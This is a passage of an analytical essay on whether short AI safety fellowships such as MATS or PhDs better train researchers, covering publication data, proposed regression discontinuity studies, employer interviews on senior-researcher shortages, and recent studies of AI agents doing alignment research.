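Publication counts are less subjective, but they depend heavily on how long fellows have had to write. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* separates fellows who left after the main program from those who stayed for an extension. The times below are estimates based on research phases that start in January and June.

| Cohort | Months from start to May 2026 | Published, main program only | Published, with extension | Published, everyone |
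|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (winter 2023–24) | 28 | 14 of 26 | 19 of 25 | 65% |
| 6 (summer 2024) | 23 | 26 of 42 | 31 of 33 | 76% |
| 7 (winter 2024–25) | 16 | 19 of 27 | 37 of 46 | 77% |
| 8 (summer 2025) | 11 | 10 of 21 | 47 of 75 | 59% |
| 9 (winter 2025–26) | 4 | 12 of 87 | none yet | 14% |

The extension of the summer 2024 program, which MATS calls cohort 6.1, had the best publication record. Of its 33 fellows, 31 had published something, and the median fellow had three publications. Cohort 9 had the worst record, with 12 of 87 fellows (14%) published. The analysts gave cohort 6 about two years to publish and cohort 9 about six months, though cohort 9 may have had less time than that if its program began in January. A typical paper takes more than six months from first idea to release, so cohort 9's publication rate is almost no evidence of how good its fellows are.

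Cohort 5 had the most time to publish but did worse than cohorts 6 and 7, so time alone doesn't explain the differences between cohorts. Later fellows may have been more productive, or mentors may have moved towards experimental work that leads to papers sooner. The tracker may also have missed some older publications.

In every cohort with an extension, the fellows who stayed for it were more likely to publish. It may take the extra months to turn a project into a paper, as many fellows said in 2024. But MATS chose who stayed partly on the strength of their work, so these fellows would probably have published more even without the extension.

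Earlier success also predicts later success. The analysts used the same kinds of application data to predict who would publish, and could tell a fellow who published from one who didn't about 72–78% of the time. They tested the method on the same people they had used to build it, so it would probably do worse on new ones. In cohorts 8 and 9, the most useful predictor was the reviewers' score for applicants' earlier publications. Some of the papers credited to the program therefore reflect skills fellows already had.

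Citation counts give limited evidence of the quality of fellows' papers. In the call for its summer 2026 program, MATS reported that its first 446 fellows had co-authored more than 150 papers with over 7,400 citations, or about 49 per paper. The papers' h-index was 37, meaning that 37 papers had at least 37 citations each and the rest had no more than 37. At least three quarters of the papers were therefore below the average, and a minority of widely cited ones accounted for much of the total.

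In a survey from the third quarter of 2025, MATS asked alumni whether they had published at a top conference, which is a rough measure of quality. Of the 106 respondents in the survey's table, about 64% had published something since the program and about 33% had a paper at a top conference. Responding was voluntary, and the analysts suspected that successful alumni were more likely to respond, so the shares are probably lower among all alumni who had had the same amount of time since the program.

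Mentors forecast that 77% of the fellows they assessed in the winter of 2023–24 could publish a first-author paper at a top conference within a year. In the survey, seven of the 10 respondents from that cohort reported a top conference paper by 2025. That is close to the forecast, but the comparison is weak because the respondents were a small part of the cohort, had more than a year to publish, and may have counted papers on which they weren't the first author.

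### The missing comparison with PhDs

Nobody appears to have published a comparison between fellows and similar people who did PhDs, or even between fellows and similar people who didn't get a place. Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist who is new to AI safety, looked for the second kind of comparison at 17 programs, including MATS, ERA, Astra and the Anthropic fellowship, and found none. Kidd replied that Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS's impact in detail several times, but Coefficient Giving has not released the results. After Thomas-Walters's review appeared, ML4Good, which runs introductory courses, published its own assessment and said it would aim to include a comparison group for its next cohort.

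The lack of a comparison matters because fellows are unusually motivated. In MATS's 2024 survey, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. Thomas-Walters thinks such people are the most likely to have entered the field on their own, so a high share of alumni working in AI safety may mostly reflect whom the program chose.

Thomas-Walters proposes following up the applicants who narrowly missed a place, because predicting who will become a good researcher is so difficult that the last person admitted and the first person rejected are probably about equally able. Reviewers often have little information. According to *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy*, reviewers in the first round for Berkeley's AI PhD program are expected to spend about 10 minutes on each application. Thomas-Walters also cites a senior researcher who rated the promise of 60 junior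 researchers and later rated them again. The average hardly changed, but the changes in individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1.37 points out of 10, and one of the two strongest performers had first been rated "below average".

The usual way to estimate a program's effect from an admission cutoff is a regression discontinuity design. Researchers plot an outcome, such as whether someone works in AI safety 18 months after the decision, against the person's application score. The outcome should rise smoothly with the score. If it jumps at the cutoff, the program probably caused the jump, because little else changes there. The programs already have the scores, and much of the career information is public, so a first version of the study wouldn't need new surveys or any change to admissions.

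MATS's selection process makes it a little harder to measure the fellowship's effect by comparing applicants just above and below a cutoff. The clearest numerical cutoff in 2026 was the composite score that empirical applicants needed to reach the streams, but the streams almost never ranked the people just above it. Comparing applicants on either side of that score wouldn't show the fellowship's effect, since hardly anyone in either group got in. Researchers would need to use the line between the last person each stream chose and the first it put on the waitlist. Because each stream set its own line, they would have to compare people within streams and then combine the results.

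One cohort would also be too small to detect a modest effect. With 126 people offered places and 63 on the waitlist, a simple comparison would have about an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 20 percentage points, such as 80% working in AI safety against 60%. Detecting a 10-point gap with the same reliability would take about four such cohorts, and a regression discontinuity would need more. Thomas-Walters therefore suggests combining data from several programs. Doing so would require applicants' consent or a documented legal basis, because they gave their information for a different purpose.

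Rejected applicants may also train elsewhere. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* finds that many of the rejection letters it examined from 20 organisations suggest other programs or courses, and almost half recommend BlueDot. Someone who just missed a place at MATS might do a fellowship at Pivotal a few months later. Comparing MATS fellows with such applicants would then measure the value of MATS over the next best program, which is useful to a funder choosing between them but is weaker evidence of whether short fellowships work at all.

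Several readers objected that if 3 fellows out of 15 account for most of a program's impact, studying the 15th and 16th applicants reveals little about its value. Thomas-Walters agreed that the method estimates only the effect at the cutoff, but argued that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to succeed without a fellowship. Both points are plausible, but they can't be tested with this data because no applicants as strong as the top three were rejected. The effect at the cutoff is still the right number for a funder deciding whether to pay for 70 places instead of 60.

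Kidd objected mainly to a different proposal, from a reader who wanted MATS to admit some strong applicants at random. Kidd said that mentors volunteer their time, choose the fellows and wouldn't accept people they didn't want. Kidd also said that the most valuable results take 6 to 18 months to appear, and argued that AGI was probably only a few years away, so every cohort mattered. The belief that AGI is near has therefore become a reason not to run the kind of trial that could test whether short programs work. But as Thomas-Walters pointed out, a study of past applicants wouldn't require random admissions or slow down a cohort.

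Following up applicants who narrowly missed a fellowship could also help with the question about PhDs, if researchers recorded what each person did instead. The most informative group would be applicants who already had a PhD offer when they applied, because those who narrowly missed the fellowship would be more likely to start the PhD straight away than those who got it. Programs would need to ask about such offers on the application form. The groups would still overlap, because some fellows start a PhD afterwards, and one program might have only a few such applicants each year.

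A fairer study would also need a different outcome measure. Counting safety jobs after 18 months favours the fellowship, because the PhD students are still studying. It would be fairer to wait until they had graduated, then have experts judge each person's best work without knowing which route that person had taken. The study could also record who was choosing research problems and supervising others, which is closer to the definition of a research lead.

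Someone who applied to MATS in the summer of 2022 and started an American PhD that autumn would finish around mid-2028 at the median pace. MATS was still small in 2022, so a study with enough people would probably need the larger, later cohorts, and most PhD students in those cohorts will graduate in 2029 or later.

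## The shortage of senior researchers and the effect of AI on junior work

MATS has twice interviewed employers about how well the training worked. In the winter and spring of 2024, its staff spoke to 31 people, including senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders and policy experts, for 30 minutes to two hours each. In late 2025, John Teichman interviewed another 23 for MATS, mostly team leads, program leads, founders and hiring managers at AI companies, nonprofits, think tanks, funders and government bodies. Both rounds were mainly about technical research, though the second included a few interviews about governance.

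MATS has an interest in the answers because it trains the people these employers hire, and it ended its account of the 2025 interviews with an appeal for donations. It also published impressions instead of counts, so outsiders can't tell how many interviewees held a given view. Still, several findings are awkward for a program that lasts a few months, which makes them easier to believe.

### What employers wanted

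After the 2024 interviews, MATS sorted researchers into three types. Iterators run experiments quickly and use each result to plan the next experiment. Connectors link theory with experiments and start new lines of research. MATS put Evan Hubinger, its first mentor, in this group. Amplifiers can follow the research, but their main strengths are communication and managing people and projects.

| Employer or funder in 2024 | Wanted most | Wanted next |
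|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at frontier labs | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Technical organisations with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators | Machine learning engineers |
| Technical organisations with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Funders of independent researchers | Iterators | Connectors |

Few employers were looking for Connectors. Most small organisations had formed around the ideas of a founder who was a Connector and needed people to carry those ideas out. One reader of the study objected that asking existing organisations how many Connectors they need is like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. MATS replied that it had deliberately said little about the needs of organisations that didn't exist yet.

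This demand suited short fellowships. MATS thought it could turn someone with technical ability into a useful Iterator fairly quickly by giving them a problem and a supportive community. Connectors needed long periods of study and debate with busy professionals and would produce little along the way, which sounds much more like a PhD than a ten-week program in Berkeley.

By late 2025 the main complaint was a lack of senior people to supervise juniors. Mentoring gets worse when a senior researcher takes on too many people, so some organisations couldn't grow even though they had money. They hired only people who needed little supervision, and they gave more weight to the opinion of a colleague who had worked with the candidate than to interviews, credentials or even publications. A few of the larger organisations could have supervised more people, but internal headcount limits stopped them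 from hiring.

Technical organisations still mostly wanted Iterators, but most of those interviewed expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over more of the day-to-day experiments. Interviewees in 2024 had made no consistent prediction about future needs. When a reader asked how well the earlier findings had held up, Teichman replied that the three types still seemed useful, but had not formally checked. Teichman wrote that labs still wanted Iterators but admitted that AI would largely replace their skills within a few years.

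Interviewees also thought AI was making it harder for juniors to be useful. Experienced engineers notice and correct badly designed AI-written code, while junior engineers often accept it and build on it until someone has to rewrite it all. Employers expected to need fewer people for junior technical work within two to five years. These are managers' impressions, and MATS did not measure how much work juniors and seniors got done with AI tools.

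The interviewees suggested six improvements to the programs:

- Give employers longer to assess candidates in realistic conditions before deciding whether to hire them.
- Run four-week work trials purely for hiring, which would let employers screen four or five times as many people but produce less research.
- Have each mentor write a standard evaluation of the fellow's research taste, speed, communication and independence.
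- Let technical fellows practise on large shared codebases like the ones companies use.
- Place governance fellows in real policy work, for instance in congressional offices or government agencies.
- Teach fellows more about forecasting, the economics of computing and which threats from AI are plausible.

In asking for longer assessments, employers said three-month projects are often too short to show whether someone can do research independently or does well only under close supervision, which is roughly the difference between a research lead and a contributor. The MATS extension probably helps. But most of the six suggestions would make it easier to choose juniors or make them useful sooner, and none would add senior researchers quickly.

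### Job advertisements and research managers

Job advertisements, which don't depend on MATS, provide a check on the interviews. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) counted the 69 jobs that eight AI safety organisations were advertising on June 17, 2026. Four of them (about 6%) were open to people early in their careers, and about 32 (46%) had senior titles. The count left out Anthropic's listings because most of them aren't for safety work, but they had a similar share of early-career jobs.

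The 6% figure is less exact than it looks. A job counted as open to early-career applicants if its title included a word such as "junior" or "fellow", or if the advertisement asked for no more than two years' experience. Only 11 of the 69 advertisements stated a minimum level of experience, and the median among those was four years. Most of the titles that weren't explicitly senior didn't indicate a level, so the share open to juniors could be well above 6%, though probably not above 54%.

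Senior jobs also tend to stay open longer, so a count on a single day exaggerates their share of hiring. If a senior job takes six months to fill and a junior one takes two, an organisation that hires equal numbers of each will have three senior vacancies for every junior one on a typical day. Some of the senior titles, such as chief of staff, have little to do with supervising research. The snapshot is evidence that juniors have few advertised jobs to apply for, but weaker evidence that the field lacks senior researchers.

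Scarce senior researchers could be better used if other people took over part of their work. In *The most overlooked roles in AI safety*, 80,000 Hours calls research management a substantial bottleneck and argues that good research managers often don't need to be great researchers, since project managers, people managers and executive coaches can all do the job well. It also expects the field to need more mid-career people who can check AI systems' work and coordinate teams of humans and AIs. The piece reports a conversation with Kidd, so it doesn't independently support the MATS interviews, although 80,000 Hours adds that other leaders in the field say similar things.

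Someone at MATS estimated in 2024 that one manager lets an organisation employ five to ten more Iterators. Yet Kidd said on Into AI Safety that relatively few MATS alumni had taken jobs suited to Amplifiers and that the field had no clear way of training them. According to 80,000 Hours, the people who care most about AI safety generally want to do research themselves. A PhD wouldn't fix the shortage of managers, since it trains researchers.

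### Whether short programs caused the shortage

A field that grows quickly will be short of experienced people however it trains them. Suppose it grows by a fraction g each year, and newcomers take s years to become able to supervise others. If everyone stays, the number of juniors for each senior is:

Juniors per senior = (1 + g)^s − 1

| Growth per year | Juniors per senior if training takes 5 years | If it takes 7 years |
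|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 25% | 2.1 | 3.8 |
| 50% | 6.6 | 16 |
| 100% | 31 | 127 |

Gleave estimates that it takes five years to become a research lead. In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd estimates that the number of working researchers grows by about 25% a year. Those figures imply about two juniors for each senior, but many people never learn to supervise research or don't want to. If only half of the seniors supervise, there are about five other researchers for each supervisor.

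The type of training could change this ratio. If PhDs raised the share of people who become able to supervise from half to three quarters, the ratio would fall from about five to about three. If people who skip a PhD took seven years instead of five to become able to supervise, it would rise to more than eight. Either change would take years to appear, because people entering the field now are not yet senior.

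This delay means the move from PhD fellowships to short mentored programs can explain little of the shortage that employers described in late 2025. On Gleave's estimate, most of the people who could supervise by then had entered the field by 2020, before MATS existed. Even if Open Philanthropy had kept its PhD fellowship, a student who started a degree in the autumn of 2023 would not have graduated until about 2028 or 2029. The fellowship took at most 11 students a year, so its end could make senior researchers slightly scarcer around 2030.

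The shortage of supervisors also predates the large fellowships. In 2022, SERI said mentors' time was the main limit on its program, and one of the people behind the 2024 interviews thought many research agendas could each have taken on more than 100 Iterators with enough managers.

Short programs probably made competition for junior jobs worse. Kidd reports that applications to MATS are growing by about 80% a year. If the number of working researchers grows by 25% a year, the number of applicants per researcher rises by 44% a year and doubles in just under two years. Some of those applications must come from programs advertising widely and paying well, though ChatGPT and recent news about AI have also attracted people. Employers with that many applicants can be very selective even if the number of supervisors hasn't changed.

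MATS has plenty of mentors even though employers are short of them. Kidd said on the podcast that 275 people had applied to mentor in the summer of 2026 and that MATS had to reject about 80% of them. He estimated that at least 100 of the mentors it has turned away were good enough, and MATS has passed their names to other programs. MATS probably finds mentors more easily because mentoring a fellow may take an hour or two a week for a few months, whereas a new employee needs a salary and years of supervision. A short fellowship can use senior people's spare time, but an employer has to find them a permanent place in a team.

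Fast growth creates another problem that the formula leaves out. One commenter on *AI safety undervalues founders* compared the field to "Eternal September", the period starting in 1993 when newcomers to the discussion network Usenet arrived faster than existing users could teach them its customs. In a field that grows slowly enough, each group of newcomers has time to learn what is already known and pass it on. The same problem would occur with PhD students if they arrived as quickly, though each would have longer to learn.

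### Experimenters and strategists

The same essay led to the public argument about whether MATS fellows have been getting better or worse. The dispute was largely about which abilities the program selects for. Kidd, who wrote the essay with ChatGPT, argued that the field gives too little status to people who start organisations and that its growth is limited mainly by the supply of founders and training programs. The critic, who hires for Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that runs LessWrong, replied that MATS was getting better at supplying machine learning researchers but worse at supplying people with strategic judgement.

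The critic thought money explained much of this. AI companies that want machine learning researchers have the most to spend, and their jobs attract the most applicants, so a program that measures its success by where its fellows get hired will drift towards what those companies want. Applicants would learn to look like the people MATS accepts, and its staff might not notice. The critic also thought the staff had a harder time steering the program because few of them do the kind of research they are trying to teach.

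Kidd called mentors' growing preference for fellows who can carry out research "a feature, not a bug". The share of fellows who looked like Connectors seemed to have fallen, but Kidd believed their number had generally risen as the program grew, because MATS chooses mentors with varied research interests. MATS had tried reading groups and workshops on strategy many times, but few fellows engaged with them. Kidd also said that most of the technical mentors the critic admired thought people could learn strategy and research taste on the job.

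The critic agreed that people can often learn these things on the job, but was very pessimistic about recruiting people who didn't seem to care deeply about the risk of extinction. The critic then explained that this was mainly about hiring for Lightcone, and felt much less strongly about it for the field as a whole. Someone who had attended MATS in both 2023 and 2025 remembered more very impressive people in the earlier cohort, but also more very incompetent ones, and thought quality had probably fallen slightly. They said most of the 2025 fellows were very concerned about extinction risk, but some seemed never to have thought about it. Another commenter suggested that people who had been interested in safety for years had already applied to the early cohorts, so the larger, later ones inevitably had a smaller proportion of them.

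Fellows who want to spend their time thinking have few places to do it. One applicant with no PhD or coding skills found that most mentors wanted help testing very specific hypotheses. A mentor in the same discussion had spent a three-month internship in 2017 mostly thinking about AI safety. The internship produced only some blog posts, but the mentor believed it had encouraged deeper thinking later, and picked people for a recent MATS cohort who would be happy to work the same way. This would be a reasonable way to train Connectors, but it is risky for a fellow whose next employer wants to see a paper.

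Kidd expected mentors to value strategic knowledge more as AI replaced or supplemented Iterators. If that happened, changes in AI could move the program closer to what the critic wanted without Kidd or the critic persuading the other.

### What AI agents can do

AI systems can already do some of the work that short fellowships teach. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested AI agents on ten known problems, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users instead of telling them the truth) and vulnerability to jailbreaks. For each problem, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed training methods, trained a small open model with them and checked its scores on several benchmarks. Each attempt took about 30 minutes of training on one chip, and the agents could see one another's results.

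The agents' best methods reduced all ten problems and worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen. For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years in technical AI safety worked on seven of the problems. Each had up to eight hours to write down an idea for one problem. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, excluding the chips, and the researchers earned $150 an hour.

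Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was unequal. The researchers never saw how their ideas performed and couldn't improve them, while the agents tried roughly 150 methods per problem and only the best one counted. In a second experiment, the agents started 30 runs with a researcher's idea and 30 with their own ideas. Surprisingly, both groups did about equally well, so in this setting at least, guidance from an experienced person didn't help.

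*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested AI models' research judgement directly. Experienced safety researchers scored AI-written research proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The study then asked AI models to pick the better proposal in 92 pairs of proposals where the scores clearly favoured one. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher. Almost every model did about as well as guessing, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, which were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

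The difference between 60% and 77% is uncertain because, with only 92 pairs, each model's score could be off by about ten percentage points. Fable 5 got 69% right on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions, so it got only about 4 of the other 18 right. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that on those 18 pairs models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its assigned question, so a correctable habit may explain much of the gap. A commenter on *TASTE* also doubted that either the people or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

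Other tests from the autumn of 2026 suggest that AI systems are better at some kinds of judgement than others. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave models a fixed research problem and had them decide which experiments to run, while a separate AI system wrote the code. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much computing time as the best human expert to reach the same result. On this measure, the leading models' advantage has doubled about every three months since December 2025. But Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose tasks with quick feedback.

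*Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) reports that in political economy, the newest models design better studies than those a leading scholar has published, but mostly don't choose better questions. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared over 90,000 AI-written proposals with papers later published by people in the same fields. The proposals covered similar topics and methods but rarely matched the concrete approaches researchers used, and expert reviewers thought they lagged most in their chances of success. The comparison favours people somewhat, because researchers tend to publish the projects that worked.

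### What this means for training

The study by Chen and colleagues doesn't fit very well with the simplest reading, which is that AI will carry out the experiments and people will supply the judgement, so training should shift towards judgement. The 28 researchers were proposing ideas, which is part of a research lead's job, and they had more experience than most people starting a fellowship. The agents did better because a benchmark could score each attempt quickly. AI systems have done best where results are quick to check, whether the task was to run an experiment or to think of one.

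The ability of AI agents to do work with a quick, clear score is a problem for short fellowships, because fellows need results within a few months and that kind of work is the easiest to finish in time. A fellow who spends 12 weeks improving a model's score on a safety benchmark is practising something that agents can now do for a few dollars an hour. Anthropic's fellows seem to be helping automate this work, since Chen and Baig, each first author on one of the two August papers, were fellows there.

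MATS has begun to select applicants for judgement, though this does not teach them the skill. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* reports that about 394 of the roughly 600 empirical applicants who reached the streams in 2026 took a test in which they assessed a hypothetical research direction. Applicants caught misusing AI tools receive a separate result.

AI's effect on the value of a PhD depends on how long people keep their advantage over AI in judgement. In the worked example comparing a PhD with a half-year fellowship, the PhD was the better choice if it made each later year of work about 1.4 times as valuable, or 2.0 times with shorter timelines. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half the value of a researcher's work comes from running experiments and half from judgement, and that a PhD doubles the value of the judgement. Each year of the graduate's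 work is then worth 1.5 times as much as a fellow's. If AI takes over the experiments for both of them, only judgement is left and the ratio rises to 2.0, which matches the higher threshold.

But if AI systems also catch up on judgement before the student graduates, the PhD loses that advantage. A student who starts an American PhD in 2026 will finish around 2032, and the trend on Jaffe and Sherburn's test makes it hard to be confident that people will still be ahead then. AI systems' weak results on *TASTE* and *IdeaTaste* suggest that choosing problems will take longer to automate than designing experiments.

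AI may also make short fellowships better at teaching judgement. Kidd thinks people develop research taste mainly by testing many hypotheses, and Gleave, in arguing for PhDs, assumes that testing one idea can take six months. A fellow with capable agents might test dozens of ideas in 12 weeks. They would still need to notice when an agent's code or conclusion was wrong, which employers say juniors are bad at, so fellows probably need some practice doing the work by hand.

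Baig and colleagues also found that, before discussing the proposals, the researchers in their study agreed about which was better only 53% of the time, hardly more than chance. This bears on Gleave's claim that an experienced supervisor can often tell at once whether an idea is promising. The researchers were judging AI-written proposals, perhaps often outside their own specialties, and a supervisor who knows a student's topic well should do better. But if experts' first impressions are even half that unreliable, students in either kind of program may learn more by running an experiment than by asking whether it is worth running.
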